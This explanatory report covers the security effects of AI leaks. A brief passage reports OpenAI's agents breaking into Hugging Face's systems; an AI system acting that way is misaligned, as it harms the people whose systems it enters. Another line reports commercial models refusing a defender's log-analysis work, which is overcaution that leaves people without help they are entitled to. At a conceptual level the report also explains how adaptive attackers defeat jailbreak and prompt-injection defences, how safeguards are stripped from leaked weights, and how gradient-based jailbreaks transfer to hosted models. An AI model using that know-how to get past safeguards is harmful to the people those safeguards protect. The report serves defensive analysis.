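Nobody has publicly documented an attack on Claude Code that relied on the leaked source. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw CVE-2026-35021 on 7 April and recorded a working demonstration but no active exploitation, according to the April version of MITRE's record. OpenCVE shows that the flaw is not on the US list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

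The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring. A company that investigates a break-in may discover which flaw the intruder used, but it will rarely learn how the intruder found it. Records may also be missing. Phoenix complains that Claude Code kept no log of one of the behaviours it reported, so a victim's files might show only that the program had run. An attacker who found a good flaw in April would also have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

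Zscaler also warned that the source makes known flaws much easier to exploit, and named the two that Donenfeld and Vanunu had published in February. An attacker who can read the surrounding code could probably design a more reliable attack on them. But that attack would work only on installations without the fixes, and Anthropic updates most installations automatically.

Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that the leaked material was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but gave meaningful insight into how Claude Code handles input, enforces permissions and resists abuse. Adversa used that insight to find a flaw in two days, but so far nobody has shown that a criminal has done the same.

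### Fake copies

The harm that security companies documented came from files passed off as the leak. On 3 April, Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reported that Zscaler's researchers had found a GitHub repository offering the leaked code. The owner claimed in the description to have rebuilt the source into a working version with "unlocked" business features and no message limit. Zscaler found the page near the top of Google's results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code".

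People who downloaded the archive and ran the program inside it installed two pieces of malware, Vidar and GhostSocks. Vidar steals saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the tokens that keep a user logged in to websites. GhostSocks lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer, so the traffic seems to come from an ordinary home.

In *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, Trend Micro, another security company, describes scanning GitHub for repositories created within a week of the leak that used keywords related to it. It found 104 and confirmed that two of them delivered malware. That is about 2%, although the company does not say that it cleared the other 102. The count of two may also be too high, because Zscaler found no working download in the second repository when it looked.

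The criminals had been running the same operation since at least February. Trend Micro found 38 archives that imitated more than 25 brands, including GitHub's Copilot, a financial data terminal, a voice changer and a 3D printing program. Every archive installed the same malware. When GitHub removed a repository, the operators opened a new account and continued, often with a different brand. The leak gave them a fashionable name to use. Trend Micro writes that the attackers needed the hype around the leak and "did not need the source code itself."

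They adopted that name quickly. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* dates the first archive to 14:05 Pacific time on 31 March, around the time Phoenix sent its first report to Anthropic. By 7 April the main repository had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, and people had downloaded its current archive 533 times. By then the operators had added a third piece of malware, PureLog Stealer, which also steals passwords and wallets.

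The number of victims is hard to estimate from the 533 downloads. That figure leaves out downloads of two earlier archives, whose counts disappeared when the operators replaced them. But it presumably includes downloads by security researchers, automatic scanners, and people who never opened the file. The malware also runs only on Windows. Stars and forks are even weaker evidence, since criminals can buy or generate them to make a repository look trustworthy.

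The total would in any case be too high as a measure of the leak's marginal risk, because without the leak the same people would have kept distributing the same malware under other names, some of which would also have attracted victims. The leak might still have added significant risk, because people looking for leaked source code are often programmers, whose computers may hold the keys to their employers' systems. Trend Micro advises companies to replace programmers' credentials regularly, so that stolen ones soon stop working.

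Anthropic's takedowns could have made the problem slightly worse, because as genuine copies disappeared from GitHub, people searching for the code there would have been more likely to find a fake. Nobody seems to have measured this. GitHub blocked the first account behind the campaign, but the operator continued under another with almost the same name.

The real source would be more useful for a different kind of deception, in which someone adds a few lines that steal data and offers the result as a free or improved Claude Code. Unlike the archives in Trend Micro's study, such a copy could work as a coding agent, so the victim would have little reason to suspect it. A coding agent is also a good place to hide spyware, because users expect it to read their files, run commands and connect to the internet, and they willingly enter their account key. Bischoping warns of such lookalikes.

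Zscaler goes further and says that criminals are already spreading versions of the leaked code with backdoors or data theft built in, but the only case it describes in detail is the fake repository, where the download was a malware installer labelled as Claude Code. Copies of the actual program with malware added are plausible, and perhaps likely given how many copies exist, but neither Zscaler nor Trend Micro has described a specific example.

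A separate attack on the same day caused some confusion. For about three hours on the morning of 31 March, npm carried malicious versions of Axios, a widely used programming library. Zscaler warned that people who updated Claude Code through npm that day might have installed them. The malicious versions were gone by 3:29 UTC, before Chaofan Shou announced the leak, so the attack did not make use of the leaked code.

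### Why unofficial forks stay vulnerable

A fork made without malicious intent can also be dangerous. Anyone who copied version 2.1.88 on 31 March also copied the flaw that Adversa was about to report. Anthropic apparently fixed the flaw for its own customers within days, but it could not change the copies.

The official program depends heavily on automatic updates. According to a GitLab advisory, users with the standard settings received the February fix for CVE-2026-25724 automatically. Anthropic can also retire old versions. After the flaw that Cymulate found, it forced everyone with a version older than 1.0.24 to update, according to another GitLab advisory. Neither method works on a fork unless the fork still fetches its updates from Anthropic, and then the official program would replace it.

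The fork's owner therefore has to maintain it. Anthropic does not publish the source of its fixes, so the owner has to use the release notes or the new minified code to work out what changed. The release notes may not help much, since they described the flaw that Adversa found as "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation", which few people would recognise as a warning that their block rules might not work. Someone then has to write the fix, and every user of the fork has to install it.

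Fork owners could in principle fix this flaw by switching on the corrected component, which was already in the leaked source. The source may not contain fixes for flaws discovered later. By mid-July Claude Code had reached version 2.1.214, and an unmaintained fork would have missed every security fix released since the leak.

Attackers have an easier job, because they can read what was wrong with the old version in a public advisory and find the exact code that a fork still contains in the leaked source. The leaked source stays accurate for an unmaintained fork, but it goes out of date for the official program as Anthropic changes the code. Chester found the source map from early 2025 of little use eight months later because Anthropic had rewritten so much.

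The usual warning systems may also miss a fork. Databases such as GitLab's list Claude Code's flaws under its official npm package name. A company that checks its computers for that name will find an outdated official copy but could easily overlook the same code under a different name.

Independent rewrites such as claw-code may reproduce mistakes in Claude Code's design if the developer or AI agent writing them follows the original closely. This can happen even when the rewrite is in another language and doesn't contain Anthropic's exact code. Rewrites may also introduce new mistakes. Anthropic's updates don't fix these programs, so their users depend on the maintainers for fixes.

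The number of people exposed in this way is unknown. GitHub counts how often people copy a repository, but not how often they run the code, and many of those who copied the leaked code probably only wanted to read or keep it. Zscaler advises against running it at all, and most people lose very little by following that advice, because the official program is available and gets the fixes.

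## What does an attacker gain from knowing a model's design or safeguards?

The Claude Code leak exposed the software around a model but not the model itself. Outsiders can also learn about a model or its safeguards without having the weights, for example by working out how wide its layers are, reading its system prompt or finding out what its filters look for. Knowing how a safeguard works can help an attacker a good deal, but knowing a model's size helps very little.

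### Measuring a model through its interface

Developers of commercial models often keep the architecture secret. OpenAI, for example, left the model's size out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that someone with ordinary customer access could find the exact size of one dimension of several OpenAI models.

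Their method depends on the last step of a language model's calculation. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. In symbols:

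s = W × h

Here h is the hidden vector, W is the fixed matrix and s is the list of scores. The model's width, d, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA 1 models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

A made-up model with five tokens and a width of 2 shows how the scores give d away.

| Token | Row of W | Scores for prompt A, where h = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt B, where h = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt C, where h = (5, 0) |
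|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ran | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| the | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| blue | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores. The list for prompt B is not a multiple of the list for prompt A, so the width must be at least 2. But the list for prompt C is exactly twice list B minus list A for all five tokens. For "the", that is 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. Every further prompt will also give a mixture of lists A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The smallest number of lists that can be mixed to produce all the others is called the rank. Here the rank is 2, which equals the width, d.

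The same thing happens with thousands of dimensions. The rank can never exceed d, and it equals d if the prompts are varied enough and the matrix uses all d dimensions. Computers round numbers, so a new list is never an exact mixture of the old ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the point where the contribution of each further dimension suddenly drops to almost nothing. For an open model with a width of 2,048, they found the drop at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they measured 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

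OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team could reconstruct the full list of scores by combining these two features.

With OpenAI's permission, the team measured the width of five models that were on sale in January 2024. Measuring ada (1,024) cost about $1, and measuring babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536) cost about $2 each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were correct but asked the team not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models.

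In March, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had independently found much the same method, published an estimate for that model anyway in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their measurement for a slightly later version was between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and faulty data would only push the measurement up. OpenAI's request for discretion from one team did not stop another from making the same measurement.

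Carlini and colleagues also recovered all of W for ada ($4) and babbage ($12), except for a transformation that no outsider could determine from the scores. They then deleted the data. Their attack was the first to take precise information of this kind from a commercial language model, but W is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA 1 model, it would contain 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million out of roughly 7 billion. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to the other layers.

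### Did closing the interface work?

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. According to *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, OpenAI made its change on 3 March 2024. Customers could still influence which token the model chose, but their adjustments no longer affected the probabilities the interface reported.

Most providers have removed the adjustment altogether, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI still documents it for some models. Ellis and colleagues tested whether an outsider could infer a model's architecture without it. The only token probability their method, NightVision, uses is that of the token the model produced. It also measures how long the model takes to respond to long prompts, since a model with more layers takes longer.

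On 32 open models whose true sizes are public, NightVision's estimates of width were off by 23% on average, although four were exactly right. For models with at least 3 billion parameters (weights), its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. A rough width estimate took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier method would have needed. The median budget of about 400 billion tokens would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million, whereas Carlini and colleagues paid at most $800 for an exact width.

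The 2024 changes therefore seem to have worked fairly well, although they did not make measurement impossible. NightVision may also be less accurate in practice than in its tests, because the researchers ran the models themselves. They say that timing is less reliable when an outsider doesn't know the provider's hardware and software. Its width estimate also requires an interface that reports probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (October 2025) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still reported them, and only for a handful of models.

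But some ways of estimating a model's size need no special features. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks a model obscure factual questions, such as when a little-known institution was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its weights. Earlier research suggests that each weight holds only about two to four bits of factual knowledge, so a model that answers more of these questions correctly must be larger. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and applied it to 97 closed ones.

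The estimates have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction, so a model that the test puts at 900 billion parameters could plausibly have anywhere from 300 billion to 2.7 trillion. The test also underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer. Estimates based on a model's price and speed can be somewhat more accurate, but they may still be wrong by a factor of two or more. A provider can't hide any of these clues without making the product worse, so the approximate size of a commercial model was never much of a secret.

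Knowing the exact width doesn't seem to help an attacker much either. Carlini and colleagues wrote that there appeared to be "no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer", though they thought it might improve other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor build a better model. They also saw advantages for customers, who could use the same measurements to detect when a provider had changed their model without telling them.

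The interface features that revealed the model's width may have been more sensitive than the width itself. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the probabilities that an interface exposes to recover hidden prompts, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies in theory how far the low rank of a model's scores could help someone learn its behaviour. Restricting the interface also makes this kind of work harder, which may be a better reason to do it than keeping the width secret.

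### Why it helps to know the defence

Each safeguard depends on an assumption about what an attack will look like, and a description of the safeguard often reveals that assumption. For example, an attacker who learns that a model's filter checks the user's messages but not the files an agent opens knows to try an attack through those files. Knowing that the model has 80 layers would not reveal which requests the filter will miss.

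Safeguards have done badly in tests against attackers who take their design into account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that it acts against the user.

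Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Their tests mainly reused lists of old attacks or ran general-purpose attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. They tailored automated attacks to each defence, gave them plenty of computing power, and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

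The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, which trains the model to resist known attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. For two others that rely on extra instructions in the prompt, the rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. On a selection of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

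These figures combine the effects of knowledge, effort and computing power, so they don't show what an attacker would gain from a leak. A test of a defence called MELON comes closer to measuring that gain. MELON looks for prompt injections with a hidden check that its designers assumed attackers would not know about. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When the researchers supplied full details from MELON's paper and code, the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

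Full disclosure of MELON therefore raised the attack success rate by 19 percentage points. The defence stopped 24 attacks in 100 while it was secret and five in 100 once it was known. Most of its protection depended on secrecy, but even while it was secret, about three-quarters of the attacks succeeded. These results cover one defence on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

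Keeping a filter's design private also gave no visible advantage in tests where attackers could see the filter's verdict and confidence after each attempt. Three of the four filters tested were variations on a published design, while the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor and two of the others. They succeeded least often, 71% of the time, against PIGuard, a published filter.

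Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks generous resources to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their approach follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Real attackers may not get as much feedback, because a commercial provider can limit how many requests a customer sends and close accounts that look suspicious. Inside knowledge is probably worth more under those conditions than in the tests, because an attacker who knows the defence can waste fewer attempts.

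### Cylance: a malware filter that trusted the wrong things

Safeguards that run on customers' devices are especially easy to study. One example is CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to detect malicious programs. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber described how they had reverse-engineered it.

The researchers recovered the kinds of features the network used to classify files and found a strong bias in what it classified as safe. According to KuppingerCole's *How to Train Your AI*, the product contained a second model that approved certain kinds of software, such as popular games, supposedly because the main model had raised too many false alarms. The researchers could get the product to treat a malicious file as safe by making a simple change to it.

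TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the bypass worked for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, found a 50% success rate in its own tests. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) says the difference hardly matters because an attacker would need little effort or skill at either rate.

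Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day the researchers published it, and began sending customers a fix automatically on 21 July. BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the problem was a "universal bypass", saying that it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. The fix added checks for tampering, made the network less dependent on any one group of features, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the updated product had detected every variation tried by SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry had asked to check the fix, including the original technique and some others.

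The CERT Coordination Center was less confident. It expected the fix to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to fool the model, since people had fooled similar neural networks in other fields. It advised customers not to rely on the patch alone. The SE Labs result doesn't settle this, because a test of known and expected techniques can't rule out unexpected ones.

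In this case, knowledge of the safeguard gave attackers a technique that worked on many kinds of malware and could be used by people who could never have analysed the neural network themselves. The advantage was short-lived, at least for the published technique, because Cylance could replace the affected parts within days.

### NeuralHash: one check among several

Apple's NeuralHash shows how much an attacker's gain depends on what else protects a system. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child abuse images. The system would use NeuralHash to turn each image into a short code, or hash. NeuralHash was meant to give an image and a slightly altered copy the same hash, and to give different images different hashes.

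An early version of NeuralHash was already on iPhones. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that on 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that he had extracted the algorithm from iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes a report that within hours someone else claimed a collision (two different images with the same code).

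Apple replied that Ygvar had found a generic version, not the one it planned to use, and that it had always intended to let outside researchers inspect the algorithm. Once an account had 30 matches, a second, private algorithm on Apple's servers would check the images, and then a person would look at them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who criticized the plan, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought the most anyone could do with them was "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images".

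The security blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, from Educated Guesswork, describes two goals an attacker might have. The first is to disguise a real abuse image so that Apple's system misses it, which requires only knowledge of the algorithm. Apple had little protection against this, but the system only covered photos that people chose to upload to iCloud, so it was not much of an obstacle to anyone determined to avoid it. The second is to frame an innocent person with a harmless image that matches the database. For that, the attacker would also need a code from the database, which Apple kept secret, and would have to get past a second algorithm and a human reviewer.

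The blog concludes that the collision changed little, which seems right as far as the risk of framing someone is concerned. The collision showed that NeuralHash could make a particular mistake, but Apple had assumed it would when designing the rest of the system. The researchers who tested Cylance, by contrast, got past a check that customers were relying on.

The filters around a hosted model are usually harder to study than either of these because they run on the provider's computers, so an outsider can only send requests and see what comes back. A developer that leaked such a filter's code and weights would lose that advantage and be in roughly the position Cylance and Apple were in from the start.

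### Should a system prompt be secret?

Leaked system prompts attract a lot of attention, partly because anyone can read them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

Keeping a system prompt secret is unrealistic. OWASP points out that people can discover most of the rules in a prompt by using the product and watching how it responds, even if they never see the exact wording. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering the substance of the system prompts of all 41 commercial models it tested. Nobody needed to do this for Claude Code, because every customer already had its prompts in the minified program.

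The other reason is that a prompt is a weak place to enforce a rule. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose instructions limit transactions to $5,000 a day. If only those instructions enforce the limit, a customer may be able to persuade the chatbot to exceed it, and might well try without having read the prompt. Hiding the prompt doesn't supply the missing control. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns only what the limit is.

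A leaked prompt can still do harm. A developer may have put a password or access key in it, which an attacker could use immediately. The prompt may also name the databases and tools that an agent can reach, or the roles with special permissions, which would help an attacker choose targets. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker reads the rules in a prompt and then designs a prompt injection to get around them. The leak saves that attacker some time, even though the attack is possible only because the system relies on the prompt for protection.

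A developer can therefore test its product by assuming that the system prompt is public. If that would put customers at risk, something in the prompt belongs elsewhere. Keys should be in a store that the model can't read, and ordinary software should enforce permissions. A developer may still keep the wording private for commercial reasons, but the product's security shouldn't depend on that secrecy.

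### Which details give an attacker real power?

A working copy of a safeguard is probably the most useful thing an attacker can have, apart from live credentials, which need no further work. An attacker with a copy can test ideas privately and as often as they like, and the provider has no account to close or log to examine. The researchers who studied Cylance's product and those who studied NeuralHash had this advantage. A description of a safeguard is less useful, because the attacker still has to try each idea on the real system and risk being noticed.

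Attackers can also benefit from learning about specific mistakes. A comment that states a wrong assumption can help an attacker more than thousands of lines of correct code. There was such a comment for the flaw that Adversa AI found in Claude Code. The developer can easily remove this advantage by fixing the mistake.

Exact thresholds and lists of blocked terms are moderately useful to an attacker. They reduce guesswork, but someone who can send enough requests may discover them anyway, and the developer can change them quickly. General accounts of how a defence works seem to help less. Developers and academics already publish many of these accounts, and the MELON test suggests that a persistent attacker will often succeed without reading one.

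Journalists and competitors may be interested in a model's width, its number of layers, its internal code names and the personality its system prompt describes, but these details don't reveal what a safeguard will miss. Even the exact architecture is of little practical use to an attacker without the weights, and anyone who has the weights can usually read the layer sizes from the files.

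## What changes when the weights themselves escape?

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, alter it by further training and study it for as long as they like. An outsider who knows only its width or system prompt still has to go through the developer to use it.

People who get a copy of the escaped weights may misuse the copy itself, for example to get help with a crime that the hosted version would refuse to assist. They may also use the copy to prepare attacks on the version the developer still runs for customers.

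### Running a model without its developer

A provider's filters, logs, request limits and account bans all depend on software around the model, so a copy of the weights runs without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the developer can also no longer trace misuse to its source. If the hosted service marks its output as AI-generated, whoever runs the copy can leave the marking out, which makes fake images and text harder for websites to detect. The developer can't fix the copies either, as with forks of Claude Code.

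*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in data centres, warns that a competitor could offer a stolen model to customers at "negligible marginal cost". A thief does avoid the entire cost of training, but running a large model still takes a lot of hardware. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB, so a thief would need at least 13 data centre processors with 80 GB of memory each just to load it. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

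Copying the file is much easier than running it. At one gigabit per second, someone could move all 1,000 GB in a little over two hours. People without the hardware to run the model could still use it, because one group with enough processors could sell them access.

### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of model weights happened in March 2023. Meta had announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February, and was sending the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was to a torrent, in which people who download a file share pieces of it with others, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. Meta still sent takedown notices, including one over a GitHub project that helped people download the weights.

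The smallest LLaMA model had about 7 billion parameters and took up roughly 14 GB. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that shrank the model to about 4 GB by storing each weight less precisely, which let it run on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. Meta had meant to help researchers like these, but anyone with the leaked files could have followed their published procedure.

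In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to criticise how it had released LLaMA and to warn of fraud, malware and harassment. A month later, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. From then on, the leaked weights offered very little that people couldn't get with Meta's permission.

The LLaMA leak shows how fast people can build on escaped weights, but it is a poor guide to the harm that leaking a leading model could do today. LLaMA was weaker than the best commercial models of its time, and it had almost no safeguards to remove, since Meta had not trained the released version to refuse harmful requests.

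### Removing the safeguards

Developers now train most chat models to refuse such requests. These refusals are part of the weights and come with any copy, but someone who holds the weights can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this and concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Safety training mostly teaches a model when to decline, and often leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer. Further training can change the model's behaviour again, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

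*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that training a model further on common, harmless datasets can weaken its safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own business may make it less safe without noticing.

Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards deliberately. But once one skilled person publishes an altered model, everyone else only has to download it. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (November 2026), the publication Transformer counted over 6,500 modified models in July. That figure shows that altering released weights has become routine, but not how many people ran the models or what they did with them.

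Open-weight models are the best evidence of what would follow a leak, but they may make a leak look safer than it would be. A developer that plans to publish weights can test the worst case first. Before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these did not reach its threshold for high capability. A developer that expects to keep its weights private may rely more on filters and account bans, which would not apply to a leaked copy, and may give customers access to a model whose weights it would never have published.

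The marginal risk from a leaked model depends on how far ahead it is of the best open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues put the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at less than a year. By December 2026 it was about three months, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. A leaked commercial model might therefore give criminals capabilities a few months before they could get them from an open-weight model. A model that its developer had held back as too dangerous to release could give them a bigger advantage.

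Bengio and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from such comparisons. If people compare each new release only with the previous one, each can look acceptable while the total risk grows considerably.

### Using the copy to attack the original

With only black-box access, an attacker who slightly changes a refused request usually gets another refusal, which doesn't show whether the change brought the model closer to complying.

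An attacker who has the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how much a tiny change in each number of the model's input would raise or lower some result, such as the probability of a refusal. If the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to replace a single token in a 20-token message. Testing them all on a commercial service would take about as many requests, whereas one gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of every replacement. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one. The attacker still has to test the promising candidates, but can do so in private.

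An attack found this way is useful against the developer only if it also works on the deployed version. Researchers have mostly studied whether attacks carry over between different models, with very mixed results. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used gradients from open models to find text strings that made those models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models they couldn't inspect. The attacks succeeded on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2.

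The gradients came mainly from Vicuna, which other researchers had made from LLaMA. Within five months, then, weights that Meta had meant for approved researchers had become a tool for finding flaws in other companies' products. The leak may not have mattered here, since academics could ask Meta for the weights. The strings worked especially well against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, possibly because Vicuna's makers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

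Attacks that use images seem to carry over less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. An image designed to defeat one model almost never defeated another. The exceptions were closely related models, such as two with the same origin and slightly different training data, or two versions of one model saved at different points in training. Even then, the attacks carried over only partially.

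A third study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), helps explain the pattern. The researchers tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models. Attacks carried over more often between models whose internal calculations for ordinary text were similar. Training one model to imitate another, using only harmless material, made more attacks carry over between them.

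This suggests that a stolen copy is much more useful for preparing an attack than an unrelated open model. If the developer is still running the same weights, an attack that works on the copy should also work on the deployed model. If the developer has since retrained the model, some attacks may still work because the two versions are closely related. The attacker would also have to get past the provider's filters, which aren't in the copy.

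It is less clear how much the gradients would add. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers without a target's weights got past most published defences. The main advantage of a copy may be that attackers can work on it unobserved, as with a copied filter. Bengio and colleagues say that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, where monitoring makes the same flaws harder to find directly.

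### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

According to Bengio and colleagues, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. They distinguish thefts from leaks, so this is consistent with the case of LLaMA, whose weights got out after Meta had begun sending them to researchers.

Unconfirmed thefts are possible, since a victim might not notice or announce one. Bengio and colleagues say that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments about protecting weights. Some protections, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years. *CloakLM* explains why hosted models are particularly exposed. To serve many customers, companies run the same weights on many machines, some of them rented or in shared data centres, and leave the weights unchanged through millions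 of requests.

In autumn 2026, intruders reached some model weights at Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 business customers. In a notice on 9 November, quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said a breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

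Fireworks was breached twice. It discovered the first breach on 6 October and said in its original notice that it had not detected any unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. In the second, intruders used an outside cloud provider to get into Fireworks's development machines on 24 October, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Claims Journal attributes the exposure of the models to the first breach, while Greig links stolen datasets and "other AI-related data" to the second.

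The meaning of "incomplete models" is also unclear. Two Chinese-language reports specify that the notice concerned weights, but they translate "incomplete" differently. 林 uses a word that can mean files with parts missing, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, uses one that means unfinished. This matters because a model with missing layers may not run, whereas one whose training is unfinished usually runs but performs worse.

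Even if the weights were usable, the incident is weak evidence about how well the leading developers protect theirs. The software company Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, and many of the customer models stored there were probably adaptations of weights that anyone can download. A thief who took one of these adaptations would have gained mostly the customer's own adjustments, and perhaps some traces of the private data used to make them.

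The intruders may not have been looking for weights. Fireworks connects the attacks to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen this cost victims more than $100,000 in a day.

### Open weights in the hands of defenders

Defenders also benefit from models they can run themselves, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Stack reports that the team used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 logs. According to Fortune (2026), the commercial models that had "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. OpenAI says that when it contacted Hugging Face, the company had already started to contain the intrusion and use open-source models to reconstruct what had happened.

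Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, so it has a commercial reason to publicise their usefulness. Even so, the episode showed a practical advantage that holds regardless of that interest. A company under attack can start work without asking a provider to lift its restrictions or sending records of the attack, which may contain passwords, to another company.

Open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's claims and do some safety research that a commercial interface doesn't allow. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. The hard cases are models strong enough to help both sides substantially.

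A leak gives defenders much less of this benefit than a deliberate release does. A company's security team is unlikely to use stolen weights, if only for legal reasons, and many researchers would hesitate to publish work based on them. Criminals don't have these worries, so the same files would probably do more harm on balance if they leaked than if the developer had published them.

### Can a developer make weights safe to release?

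*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme called TaylorMLP for letting people run a model without giving them its real weights. The developer replaces some of the weights with the numbers for a Taylor series, a sum of terms that approximates a calculation more closely as terms are added. Users are not supposed to be able to work out the original weights from these numbers. The extra terms also make the model more than four times slower, which is meant to deter large-scale misuse.

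The guarantees were informal because the researchers had tested some ways of recovering the weights but had not proved mathematically that every way would fail. A security analysis broke the guarantees in 2025. Even if they had held, they would mainly have protected the developer's property, because users could still have run the model without filters or logs, though more slowly.

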